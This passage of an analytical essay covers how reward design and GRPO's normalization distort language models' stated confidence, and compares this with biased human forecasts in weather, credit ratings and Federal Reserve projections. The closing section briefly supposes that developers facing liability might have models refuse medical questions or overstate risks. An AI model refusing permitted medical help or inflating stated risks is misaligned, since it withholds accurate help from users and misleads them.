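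For all of these rewards, the slope of the expected reward is (c − p) × h(c), so the size of h(c) plays the part of the multiplier described above. It shrinks as confidence rises in the Overconfidence family, stays constant in RLCR, and grows in the Underconfidence family and the hybrid. When the true chance is 70%, their formulas give these costs for missing by 20 points:

| Reward | Cost of stating 90% | Cost of stating 50% |
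|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 0.028 | 0.033 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

Random variation in a model's reports gives it an incentive to lean towards the error that is penalised less. Tan and colleagues attribute the tilt to the model being unsure of its true chance of being right, but this can't fully explain it, because a model that can report its average estimate should do so under any of the rewards that score confidence. Suppose a model aims at a number but always writes one 20 points higher or lower, with equal probability. If the true chance is 70%, it should aim at 70% under RLCR, 60% under the hybrid and 75% under Overconfidence-1000. If the variation is only 10 points,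 it should aim at 67% under the hybrid. Even a strong tilt should therefore shift the average by only a few points, unless the reports are very noisy.

The rewards in the table differ in overall strength as well as in asymmetry. The researchers scaled them so that a right answer with full confidence earns 1 and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. On that scale, the penalty for stating 90% is only a tenth as large under Overconfidence-1000 as under RLCR. All three models started out very overconfident, so a weak penalty might leave them overconfident simply because it corrects them slowly.

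### Tilting the score compared with having one

The models stated their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on all four question sets, Qwen3-4B on two and Gemma on one. Each cell below gives the calibration bias in percentage points, with negative numbers meaning overconfidence. The scored rewards run from the most lenient on overconfidence (Overconfidence-1000, or O-1000) to the harshest (the hybrid).

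| Model and questions | Before | Right-or-wrong | O-1000 | O-4 | O-1 | RLCR | U-1 | U-4 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, BigMath | −70 | −32 | −18 | −4 | −2 | −2 | −2 | +4 | −1 |
| Qwen2.5, DeepMath | −76 | −57 | −8 | −1 | +3 | +1 | −2 | +4 | +3 |
| Qwen2.5, HotpotQA | −46 | −33 | −33 | −13 | −16 | −12 | −12 | −11 | −11 |
| Qwen2.5, modified HotpotQA | −53 | −55 | −23 | −1 | −12 | −6 | −8 | −6 | −5 |
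| Qwen3, modified HotpotQA | −43 | −38 | −33 | −21 | −14 | −15 | −14 | −16 | −18 |
| Qwen3, DeepMath | −53 | −45 | −10 | −19 | −27 | −6 | −35 | −7 | −6 |
| Gemma, modified HotpotQA | −46 | −59 | −39 | −9 | −9 | +6 | −9 | −2 | −2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the bias tends to follow the predicted order, except for Qwen3 on DeepMath. They attribute that exception to badly formatted replies, which made up more than half of the total under three of the rewards.

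The figures support a more limited conclusion. The right-or-wrong reward left the most overconfidence in all seven rows, and Overconfidence-1000 left the second most in six. Among the other rewards, a harsher penalty on overconfidence often did not reduce it. On modified HotpotQA, for example, Qwen3 became more overconfident as the reward grew harsher, from Underconfidence-1 to the hybrid. The three rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence still left the model overconfident in 18 of 21 runs, though often only slightly.

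Scoring confidence at all mattered far more than which direction of error the rule punished more. Replacing the right-or-wrong reward with RLCR moved the bias by 21 to 65 points, always towards less overconfidence. Replacing RLCR with the hybrid moved it by at most 8 points. Qwen2.5's bias shifted one to two points in the predicted direction on every question set, but the largest shift, for Gemma, was in the opposite direction to the prediction.

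Differences of a few points may be due to chance, since the paper gives no error bars and the researchers reran several training runs that had gone wrong and reported the reruns. In some of the discarded runs, Qwen2.5's confidence settled at around 10%, apparently because the model had started writing 10 to mean "ten out of ten". Reporting low confidence had also earned the model a better reward while most of its answers were wrong.

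The contrast is greatest on questions the model usually gets wrong. On the hard part of modified HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 was right 21% of the time after right-or-wrong training and had a bias of −73 points. Its bias was −14 under RLCR and −13 under the hybrid. Even a well-calibrated model will be somewhat overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones if it can't fully tell them apart. On BigMath, for example, RLCR's bias was −2 points overall, but +9 on easy problems and −19 on hard ones. This effect is much too small to explain the −73-point bias after right-or-wrong training.

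These runs also help show whether the right-or-wrong reward raises stated confidence or merely fails to lower it. Unlike Damani and colleagues, Tan and colleagues had the models state a confidence throughout this training, and they used the same prompt format before and after. Average confidence, which is accuracy minus calibration bias, rose by 4 to 22 points in all seven cases. Gemma's rose from 76% to 98%.

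Reinforcing right answers can explain only part of the increase in Gemma's average confidence. Its accuracy rose by 10 points, so by the formula given earlier, d × (r − s), reinforcement could have raised average confidence by at most 10 points, even if every right reply had stated 100% and every wrong one 0%. The rest must come from a change in the numbers the model attaches to its answers. Most of the overconfidence was there before training, but the right-or-wrong reward seems to have added to it.

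### What the harshest reward did to accuracy

On DeepMath, Qwen2.5 was right 26.4% of the time after training with the hybrid, compared with 42.4% with the right-or-wrong reward and 40.6% with RLCR. The hybrid produced good calibration (ECE 0.03), but RLCR's was nearly as good (0.05).

Failing on purpose doesn't increase the expected reward under the hybrid, so Tan and colleagues suggest a different cause. A severe penalty for overconfidence favours replies with low stated confidence. Those replies are less likely to be right, which leaves the model fewer right answers to learn from. The hybrid gives even less reward than RLCR for progress on hard problems. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% adds only 0.004 to the expected reward, about half as much as under RLCR.

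The loss of accuracy was much smaller elsewhere. On BigMath and both versions of HotpotQA, the two Qwen models were 0.6 to 2.7 points less accurate with the hybrid than with the right-or-wrong reward, while Gemma was slightly more accurate with the hybrid. On DeepMath, Qwen3 was right 74.2% of the time with the hybrid and 70.5% with RLCR. The 16-point loss therefore comes from a single run of the smaller Qwen model on problems it found difficult. More training might have reduced it, since accuracy generally rose more slowly under the rewards that penalized overconfidence more heavily.

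## How the training algorithm can distort a fair score

A proper score makes an honest probability the best report on average, but standard GRPO rescales the scores before using them. It subtracts the group's average and then divides by the group's standard deviation, which keeps updates a similar size from prompt to prompt. RLEC's developers found that this division can erase the size of an error penalty. When a model forecasts events, the division can also make one outcome count for more than the other, an asymmetry nobody chose.

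### How the division creates a penalty ratio

Suppose the true chance of rain is 70%, and a model writes two forecasts, 65% and 75%. The logarithmic score treats the 75% forecast as follows:

| Weather | Chance | Score relative to the group's average | Standard deviation | After division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 70% | +0.072 | 0.072 | +1 |
| Dry | 30% | −0.168 | 0.168 | −1 |

Before the division, the 75% forecast gains an average of 0.7 × 0.072 − 0.3 × 0.168, which is almost exactly zero. This is fair because both forecasts are five percentage points from the truth. After the division, it gains an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so training pushes the forecasts up.

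In a larger group, suppose the forecasts cluster tightly around q with a standard deviation of s. The scores then have a standard deviation of about s/q if it rains and s/(1 − q) if it doesn't. Dividing by these multiplies the wet-day scores by q/s and the dry-day scores by (1 − q)/s, which gives a penalty ratio of

w = q ÷ (1 − q)

When the true chance is 70% and forecasts are around 70%, w is 2.33. The odds of the best report are the true odds multiplied by w, so the best report rises from 70% to 84%. Once forecasts reach 84%, w is 5.4 and the best report is 93%. It then rises to 97% and continues towards 100%. If the true chance is below 50%, the same process pushes forecasts towards zero.

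The Brier score gives the same ratio, as does any other smooth, strictly proper score. Under these scores, slightly raising a report of q gains (1 − q)/q times as much when the event happens as it loses when the event doesn't. The standard deviations of the scores in the two cases have the same ratio, so dividing by them cancels the imbalance that made the score proper. The result is linear in the report, so the best report is 100% or 0%.

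This is a simplification, because real forecasts can be widely spread. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) derived similar weights and simulated the signal each forecast would receive when the true chance is 70%. When the forecasts were spread evenly from 1% to 99%, the division did almost no harm, because both outcomes then have the same standard deviation. When the forecasts peaked near 70%, the division favoured overconfident forecasts, and this effect was stronger when the forecasts clustered near 100%. With the peak near 70%, the ratio of the two standard deviations is about 2.0 instead of 2.33, which puts the best report at 82% instead of 84%.

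### Synthetic questions and gene experiments

Bereket and Leskovec first tested the effect on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own random chance of a "yes". A minimal model learned to choose a probability from 1% to 99% for each category, with the logarithmic score as its reward. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of real biological experiments. The model had to say how likely turning down one gene was to strongly change a pattern of activity in other genes. They tested it on genes it had not seen in training.

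They compared GRPO, with and without the division, to RLOO and PPO. RLOO compares each reply's score with the average score of the other replies in its group, and PPO compares it with a learned prediction of the score.

| Algorithm | Synthetic ECE | Synthetic AUROC | Gene ECE | Gene AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
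| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the synthetic questions, standard GRPO trained the model to give 99% to every category with a true chance above 50% and 1% to every category below 50%, as expected with a linear reward. The outcome the model favoured occurred 75% of the time, and the gap between 99% and 75% accounts for the whole ECE. All four algorithms had 75% accuracy, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

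The close match between RLOO and GRPO without the division is expected, because their signals differ only by a constant factor (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026).

Bereket and Leskovec also tested clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of a reply. On the synthetic questions, standard GRPO's ECE was 0.239 with or without clipping. No other algorithm's ECE exceeded 0.008, even with a very tight limit.

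The gene result shows the effect of prolonged training with standard GRPO more than the performance of a model that a careful developer would release. The researchers evaluated standard GRPO at the step that was best for the other three algorithms, long after its own validation score had started falling.

### Forecasting real events

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues ran into the same problem with a 14-billion-parameter model in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). They trained it with a Brier reward on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, along with earlier news headlines. The model saw each question only once, because a second pass would have taught it the outcomes.

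With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without it. Many of the extreme forecasts made with the division were exactly 0% or 100%, including a probability of 0.000 that Trump would say "Ukraine" at least twenty times at a press conference. Some questions really are near certain, so these shares don't measure calibration, but a forecast of exactly zero is hard to defend for an event that could happen.

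Turtel and colleagues then trained a version without the division on about 100,000 questions, most of them generated automatically. On 1,265 later questions, its ECE was 0.054, compared with 0.089 for the untrained model, 0.093 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.043 for Polymarket's prices.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a more controlled comparison with a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air. The model searches a news archive and gives a probability for each possible outcome of an event. The researchers trained it with and without the division under two rewards, and evaluated 3,188 forecasts from each version. The Brier penalty here sums over all outcomes and can reach 2, which is also the penalty for an invalid reply.

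| Reward | Brier penalty with division | Without | Invalid replies with division | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 | 3 |
| Logarithmic | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 | 13 |

The untrained model's penalty was 0.731, so training with a proper score and the division made the forecasts worse. Invalid replies explain roughly half of the gap under the Brier reward, but none of it under the logarithmic reward. When Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts that were valid in both versions, removing the division still improved scores significantly but did not significantly change accuracy. Most of the damage was to calibration, and the forecasts had become too extreme.

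Ye and colleagues also extended the theory to events with more than two outcomes. In large groups, the division changes the best report for each outcome from its true probability to that probability divided by the standard deviation of the outcome's scores, rescaled so that the total is 100%. This can make the best report less extreme than the truth. If the chance of rain is 30% but the forecasts cluster around 70%, the best report is 50%. As the forecasts come down, though, the best report drops below 30%. The proof assumes that every reply in a group draws on the same evidence, which was not true of these models because they ran separate searches for each reply.

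The full method, without the division, reduced the Brier penalty to 0.626, close to the 0.624 of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the gain came from better probabilities rather than better searching. Given the same articles, the trained model had a penalty about 0.06 lower than the untrained model's. Replacing the untrained model's articles with those the trained model had found lowered the penalty by only 0.011 to 0.016.

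Training on outcomes can also fail in the opposite direction. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) used GRPO with the division on resolved questions, and the models ended up answering 50% to everything. Levy blames noise, since a single outcome is weak evidence of the probability behind it. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets keeping the division and says it weakens these results. But the division alone probably wouldn't produce 50% on every question. Perhaps the models couldn't tell which questions were likely to resolve "yes", so the division had no consistent direction to exaggerate.

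Levy had more success with Polymarket prices as the target than with outcomes. Measured against those prices, the average logarithmic penalty of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 1.66 to 0.42, compared with 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A fixed target also avoids the tilt because each forecast has only one possible score, so dividing the group's scores by their standard deviation doesn't change which forecast is best. But the model also learns the market's mistakes.

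### What removing the division costs

Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, or other safeguards, Turtel and colleagues' model sometimes mixed Chinese with English or wrote gibberish. *GDPO* (2026) reports a more severe failure in training models to use software tools. Standard GRPO produced correctly formatted replies 76% of the time, but without the division the rate was 0%, averaged over five runs. Ye and colleagues found no such problem, and under the Brier reward their version without the division produced far fewer invalid replies than the version with it.

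*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) offers a partial explanation. The division helps when differences between rewards are reliable, but hurts when they are small and noisy, because it magnifies the noise. A format check gives a reliable reward, while the outcome of a single event is a noisy guide to its probability.

Another approach is to add a reward for staying away from the ends of the scale. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses a term proportional to 4q(1 − q), which is largest at 50%, to stop confidence from collapsing to 0% or 100%. But this makes the total reward improper. If the term has a weight of 0.1 beside a Brier penalty, the report with the highest expected reward is 79% when the true chance is 90%. According to the paper, the term also makes confidence somewhat worse at ranking answers.

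### When the event is the model's own answer

In the rain example, every forecast in a group is scored against the same weather. But when a model reports confidence in its own answers, one group can contain both right and wrong replies, and GRPO divides all their scores by the same number. The penalty ratio of q/(1 − q) therefore doesn't directly apply.

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) reports that the division can still favour the more common result under one kind of confidence reward. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, and its reward combines correctness with a Brier penalty. About two thirds of groups of eight answers will contain only right ones. Scores in these groups differ only because of small differences in confidence, which the division magnifies, so training strongly favours higher confidence. In a mixed group, most of the variation in scores comes from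 the gap between right and wrong answers, so the same differences in confidence have little effect.

Removing the division would not remove the conflict Ma and colleagues describe between improving accuracy and reducing overconfidence. They calculate that this conflict is proportional to the covariance between confidence and correctness, so it would disappear if the two were uncorrelated.

Combining the separate signals for reasoning and confidence lowered accuracy on the five mathematics sets from 60.8% to 57.3% and raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.128 to 0.258. The method with separate signals still divides each one by its standard deviation, so that division doesn't always ruin calibration.

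The comparison shows that separation helps, but it doesn't show that conflicting updates are the reason. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) suggests that the confidence signal may instead be too weak. In that study, when a model was trained on both factual accuracy and calibration, the two rewards rose and fell almost together. The model could improve its calibration reward by making more correct claims, without learning which claims were likely to be wrong.

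Ma and colleagues also found that RLCR, which combines correctness with a Brier penalty, reduced accuracy on tests other than the small AIME test. Llama-3.1-8B solved 28.8% of one set of mathematics problems after RLCR, 36.3% after ordinary GRPO and 36.5% with separate signals. On a set of programming problems, Qwen3-8B solved 26.7%, 32.0% and 31.4%, respectively. Asking for a confidence number may itself cause part of such a loss. On the mathematics tests, the same GRPO-trained Qwen3-8B scored 60.4% without that request and 57.4% with it.

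A proper reward may also fail to change a model's stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several attempts to train Qwen3-14B with GRPO and a reward like RLCR's. In the longest run, 437 steps, average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had tuned these runs only lightly, and they do not identify the cause. Perhaps the replies in each group stated nearly the same confidence, which would leave GRPO little to reinforce when it compared them, much as it learns nothing once every reply abstains.

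## How liability and blame distort forecasts and credit ratings

Human forecasters also face asymmetric penalties, from audiences, employers and courts. Viewers will complain if a meteorologist fails to predict a storm, but may not if a predicted storm never arrives. If they blame a miss w times as heavily as a false alarm, a forecaster can minimise blame by multiplying the odds of a storm by w, as a model does under a weighted Brier penalty.

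People and companies that fear blame can also respond in ways this formula leaves out, by gathering more evidence before committing to a number or by not forecasting at all. Credit rating agencies may have done both, in addition to the response the formula describes, after a change in American law.

### Open loadings and hidden ones

Caution in a forecast does no harm to its users if they can see how much was added. Suppose a house worth $200,000 has a 1% chance of burning down this year. The average loss is $2,000, and an insurer might charge $2,600. The extra 30%, called a loading, covers the insurer's costs and pays it for taking on the risk. Nobody takes the premium to mean that the chance of fire is 1.3%.

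Now suppose the insurer relies on a surveyor for the probability. The surveyor fears a lawsuit if a house described as safe burns down, and so reports 1.3% instead of 1%. The insurer takes this as an honest estimate, adds its usual 30% and charges $3,380, so the owner pays for the same caution twice.

An insurer can correct for a surveyor who always inflates the odds by 30%, but only if it knows about the inflation. Otherwise, it may take the surveyor's probability at face value and misprice the policy.

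### Rain forecasts

Hidden loadings are easy to look for in weather forecasts, because forecasters issue them every day and the outcome is soon known. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 169,163 forecasts with the rain that fell at 42 US locations between November 2004 and January 2006. The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained 5.5% of the time. With that many forecasts, chance cannot explain the gap.

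The 30% forecasts were also too high. They were no more accurate than always forecasting 18%, the average frequency of rain, so it rained after at most about 24% of them. Forecasts of 30% or less averaged 13%, but the published totals suggest that it rained after only about 7% of them. Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated, so they can be used to estimate how often it rained after them. The 7% figure comes from subtracting that estimate, and the rain after forecasts of 100%, from the total.

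A hidden loading of this size can cost users money. Suppose the true chance of rain is 5% and the forecaster says 20%. The odds of rain rise from 1:19 to 1:4, which implies a penalty ratio of 4.75. A house painter loses $100 by postponing a job and $1,000 if rain ruins fresh paint, so postponing makes sense when the chance of rain is above 10%. The painter hears 20% and postpones. Going ahead would have cost $50 on average, so postponing costs the painter an average of $50 more on each such day.

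The painter's 10% threshold already accounts for rain being ten times as bad as a wasted day, and the forecaster has counted that difference a second time. Someone who carries an umbrella only when the chance of rain is above 30% loses nothing, because they would leave it at home at either 5% or 20%.

A fixed ratio between the penalties for missed rain and false alarms doesn't fit The Weather Channel's data, even though people caught in the rain complain more than people who carried an umbrella for nothing. The channel reported a 5.5% chance of rain as 20%, which multiplies the odds by 4.3. A forecaster who always applied that ratio would say 40% when the real chance was 13%, but the channel's 40% forecasts were well calibrated.

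Bickel and Kim suspect that the editing software caused the error. The channel's meteorologists changed the probability indirectly, by editing a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". A program then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying figures that would fit the new description. The program classed any probability up to 29% as dry, so it seems to have treated all such probabilities as nearly equivalent, which would explain why the error was confined to low forecasts. The edits still appeared to help overall, because forecasts more than six days ahead, which the meteorologists rarely edited, were much worse.

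A larger study found no general lean towards rain. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, examined 12.8 million forecasts from the National Weather Service, The Weather Channel and a company called CustomWeather, made for 734 weather stations between November 2008 and October 2010. For forecasts one day ahead, the averages were:

| Provider | Average forecast, October–March | Frequency of rain | Average forecast, April–September | Frequency of rain |
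|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Weather Service | 20.1% | 21.8% | 18.9% | 22.0% |
| The Weather Channel | 24.8% | 21.6% | 22.5% | 21.8% |
| CustomWeather (24-hour forecasts) | 27.6% | 30.7% | 26.0% | 32.4% |

Only The Weather Channel's forecasts were too high on average. In the warmer months, its one-day forecasts were less than one point too high, compared with 6.4 points in the earlier study. However, the new study left out same-day forecasts, which had been 8.6 points too high in those months in the earlier study.

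The National Weather Service's low averages may partly reflect how it displays forecasts. It generally showed no number for chances below 20%, and Bickel and colleagues counted a missing number as 0%. In the warmer months, the next-day forecasts of 10% that it did give were well calibrated, and its next-day forecasts of 20% and 30% were very close to calibrated.

The best evidence that public opinion affected these forecasts is that The Weather Channel deliberately avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain. Bickel and colleagues explain that the channel expected viewers to take 50% as an admission of ignorance. In places where it rains about one day in five, a 50% forecast is informative because it is well above the average chance. The channel was avoiding a penalty for seeming unsure, much like the one that human raters impose on hedged replies from language models.

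### Credit ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act

A credit rating is a letter grade for the risk that a borrower will fail to repay. AAA is the safest grade, and anything below BBB− is called speculative. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, rating agencies gave high grades to many mortgage securities that later defaulted. Congress responded in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which increased the agencies' legal liability.

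Before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, an investor suing a credit rating agency had to show that the agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. Under the act, an investor need only show that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation. The act also made it easier for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, to penalise agencies. Almost all of this legal risk comes from ratings that are too high. An investor who loses money on a highly rated bond has a reason to sue, but investors rarely complain when a company with a poor rating pays its debts.

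One provision made the rating agencies liable as experts for any rating that appeared in the registration documents of a new security. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers include their ratings. The market for asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the provision for those securities.

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, tested whether the agencies also shaded the ratings they did issue. They collected 26,625 rating announcements for the bonds of American companies outside finance, 18,606 from before the act and 8,019 from after it. The simple averages were:

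| Measure | January 2006 to July 2010 | July 2010 to May 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | BB+ | BBB− |
| Speculative rating with no default within a year | 44.8% | 39.2% |
| Change in bond price after a downgrade | −1.02% | −0.65% |
| Change in share price after a downgrade | −2.46% | −1.25% |

Ratings improved on average, but companies' finances were also recovering from the recession. Dimitrov and colleagues compared companies with similar profits, debts and share price volatility, and found that ratings had become stricter, with the odds of a speculative rating 1.19 times as high after the act. This ratio describes how often agencies gave poor grades, not how far they inflated the chance of default, so it is not an estimate of w.

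The researchers call a speculative rating a false warning if the company does not default within a year. With similar controls, the odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high after the act. The measure is flawed because defaults within a year are uncommon even among speculative bonds. Most of an honest agency's speculative ratings would therefore be false warnings, just as an honest 20% forecast of rain is usually followed by a dry day. Counting false warnings is almost the same as counting speculative ratings, so the result supports the finding that ratings became stricter but provides little evidence about whether they became less accurate.

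The market response is more informative. If agencies downgrade companies partly to protect themselves, a downgrade gives less information about the company, and investors should react less to it. Bond prices did fall less in response to downgrades after the act than before it. Share prices also fell less, though that evidence was statistically weaker. Investors' response to upgrades did not change significantly.

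All these effects were stronger in industries where Fitch, the smallest of the three main agencies, had a small market share. Earlier research had found that Moody's and S&P protected their reputations more carefully where they faced less competition from Fitch. In the quarter of the sample with the least competition, the odds of a speculative rating were 2.27 times as high after the act as before it. The shift also grew as the bill came closer to becoming law. Ratings also became stricter after the 2001 recession, but Dimitrov and colleagues found no sign that this earlier change depended on reputation. This is evidence that the business cycle doesn't fully explain the shift around the act.

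### Why an honest adviser might shade its advice

Dimitrov and colleagues base their explanation on the model in Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), which shows how an adviser can have a reason to lie even to someone whose interests they share. Suppose an investor consults a financial adviser about an asset that is equally likely to be good or bad. The adviser's information is right with probability γ. The investor believes that the adviser is honest with probability λ, and is otherwise biased and always wants the investor to buy.

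If they meet only once, an honest adviser tells the truth and a biased one always says "buy". On hearing "buy", the investor should put the chance that the asset is good at

(1 − λ + λγ) ÷ (2 − λ)

If the adviser's information is right 90% of the time, this is 63% when the investor thinks the adviser is equally likely to be biased or honest, and 83% when the investor is 90% sure the adviser is honest. A good reputation makes future advice more effective, so even an adviser who cares only about the investor's welfare wants one.

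An adviser who will advise the same client again wants to keep a reputation for honesty, and this affects the advice today. Biased advisers say "buy" more often than honest ones, so saying "buy" lowers the adviser's reputation, even if the asset turns out well. An honest adviser with good news may therefore say "don't buy" to avoid looking biased. Morris proves that if future advice matters enough, today's advice conveys no information.

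The adviser in this model loses whatever the investor loses, and the loss is a squared error like the Brier penalty. If only the current decision mattered, the adviser would therefore do best by being honest. Reputation adds a second reward that depends on which message the adviser sends, and the combined reward is no longer proper.

A biased credit rating agency inflates grades to please the companies that pay for them. The Dodd-Frank Act increased the penalties for appearing to do this, so even an honest agency has a reason to grade low. Investors who understand this will discount a downgrade, but they can't tell whether a particular one reflects bad news or self-protection. They therefore can't recover the agency's honest estimate, as they could if it lowered every grade by a known, fixed amount.

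In Morris's model, concern for reputation also leads biased advisers to give less biased advice and helps the investor learn which advisers to trust. Any of the three effects can be the largest, so we can't tell from theory alone whether a harsher penalty for looking biased makes advice better or worse.

### Whether the ratings became worse

In *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, deHaan (2016) offers a rival explanation, arguing that investors lost trust in the agencies' company ratings because their mortgage ratings had failed, even though the company ratings had not become worse. deHaan measured several kinds of performance from 2004 to 2013 and included ratings that the agencies left unchanged, whereas Dimitrov and colleagues used only announcements.

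By most of these measures, company ratings improved or stayed the same. Of the bonds that defaulted before the crisis, 27% had an investment-grade rating (BBB− or better) a year earlier, compared with none of those that defaulted during or after it. Ratings also ranked companies by risk more accurately, and large downgrades became less common after the crisis.

deHaan did find signs of stricter grading, as Dimitrov and colleagues had. With controls for companies' finances, rating levels fell in four of six comparisons and did not change in the other two. But a stricter scale can still rank companies correctly, just as multiplying all the odds by w leaves AUROC unchanged. The two studies are therefore compatible if the agencies shifted the whole scale downwards while improving the order.

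Lenders nevertheless relied less on ratings after the crisis. Interest rates on loans followed ratings less closely, and fewer loan contracts tied the interest rate to the borrower's rating. Reliance on Fitch, which had played a smaller part in the mortgage failures, fell less than reliance on Moody's and S&P. Lenders began to rely on ratings more again in the later years of the study. The smaller drop for Fitch and the later recovery are more consistent with damaged trust than with a permanent change in the law.

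Damaged trust could explain why investors reacted less to downgrades. It is a weaker explanation for the stronger effects that Dimitrov and colleagues found where Fitch had a small market share, because they compared only ratings from Moody's and S&P, whose reputations the crisis had damaged everywhere. deHaan's "after" period also begins a year before the act, so it can't isolate the effect of liability. The best-supported conclusion is that company ratings became somewhat stricter around the time of the act. Researchers still dispute how much of that the law caused and whether the ratings became less useful.

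Ratings of bonds issued by American states moved in the opposite direction. Johnson, Abbas and LaFontant (2018), in *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields*, studied S&P's ratings from 2004 to 2014 and estimated that a state's bonds were 2.7 times as likely to receive a higher rating after the Dodd-Frank Act as before it. Upgrades became more common and downgrades less common. Johnson and colleagues take this as evidence that legal pressure improved the agencies' work, and suggest that the agencies may protect themselves by lowering ratings only on medium-risk bonds.

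Another part of the same act could have raised these ratings even if liability had no effect. It required each agency to use its symbols consistently, so that an AAA for a state would mean the same as an AAA for a company. An agency that had been rating states more harshly than companies would have had to raise its state ratings. The study shows that the act did not lower ratings everywhere, but it doesn't isolate the effect of legal risk.

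Upgrades of company ratings are the clearest case of liability improving accuracy. According to *The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies’ Reliance* (2022), after the act the agencies waited for a company's financial statements to support an upgrade for more quarters before raising its rating. Their upgrades were then less likely to be reversed or followed by a default. The change was concentrated in industries where lawsuits are common, which suggests that legal risk caused it. Downgrades, which rarely lead to lawsuits, hardly changed.

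A rating agency that waits longer before upgrading companies will make fewer mistaken upgrades, but it will leave some companies with a rating that is too low for several more quarters. Similarly, a model trained with a penalty for wrong answers answers fewer questions and gets a larger share of those right. A penalty for mistaken upgrades can therefore make upgrades more reliable while the ratings as a whole are still biased downward.

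### Inflation forecasts at the Federal Reserve

Central banks face asymmetric penalties for forecast errors even without the threat of a lawsuit. *Bias in Federal Reserve inflation forecasts* (Capistrán, 2008) found that the US central bank's staff underpredicted inflation on average from late 1968 until Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979, and overpredicted it from then until 1998. Earlier researchers had judged the forecasts unbiased because they pooled the two periods, so the errors nearly cancelled.

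An earlier version of the paper, Capistrán Carmona (2005), puts the bias since Volcker at about half a percentage point. It estimates that in this period, underestimating inflation was four times as harmful to the Federal Reserve as overestimating it. Before Volcker, underestimating it was only a third as harmful as overestimating it.

A calculation similar to the odds formula works for these forecasts, which are quantities rather than probabilities. Suppose the penalty is the squared error, multiplied by four when inflation turns out higher than forecast. If the forecaster's uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the forecast that minimizes the expected penalty is 0.55 points above the mean of that curve. If the standard deviation is two points, the gap is 1.1 points. To remove the bias, a reader therefore needs to know both the penalty ratio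 and how uncertain the forecaster was.

In this account the Federal Reserve is cautious, which is reasonable if inflation above its target does more harm than inflation below it. But its published number then combines a forecast with a policy preference. Capistrán Carmona notes that this number is not the expected rate of inflation, and that anyone who wants the expected rate must first remove the bias. An investor who mistakes the number for the expected rate will demand too much interest, just as the insurer overcharged for the house.

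The cost ratios are estimated from the forecast errors themselves, so the bias in those errors isn't independent evidence for the ratios. In a further test, the paper finds that after allowing for unequal costs, neither past errors nor commercial forecasts could have helped the staff predict their remaining errors. It also argues that slow learning is unlikely to explain the bias, because the bias lasted for years and changed direction.

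Caunedo, DiCecio and colleagues (2020) narrow the finding in *Asymmetry, Complementarities, and State Dependence in Federal Reserve Forecasts*, which lets the penalty for an error in forecasting inflation depend on errors in forecasting growth and unemployment. They found that most of the asymmetry after 1979 came from the few years when Volcker was bringing inflation down. After that, the penalties for forecasting too much and too little inflation were about equal. Policymakers may still have uneven preferences about the outcomes themselves. Kocherlakota (2025), in *Asymmetries in federal reserve objectives*, infers from their published projections that they attach an extra penalty to exceeding their long-run targets for inflation and unemployment.

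### From a developer's legal risk to a model's stated risk

Companies that sell language models could have the same incentive as the rating agencies. Suppose a user with chest pain asks a chatbot how likely it is to be a heart attack. If the chatbot answers 2% and the user dies of a heart attack, the family may sue. If it answers 20% and the user spends a needless night in hospital, a lawsuit is much less likely.

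Legal risk would change the probability a model reports only if the company changed its policy in response, the new policy changed the guidelines for grading replies, the resulting grades changed the reward, and training on that reward shifted what the model reports.

No published study appears to have measured whether greater legal exposure leads developers to adopt a policy of overstating risks. The nearest comparison is the Dodd-Frank research, which suggests that companies have other options. A developer could have its model refuse medical questions, as the rating agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings, or add a disclaimer without changing the probability.

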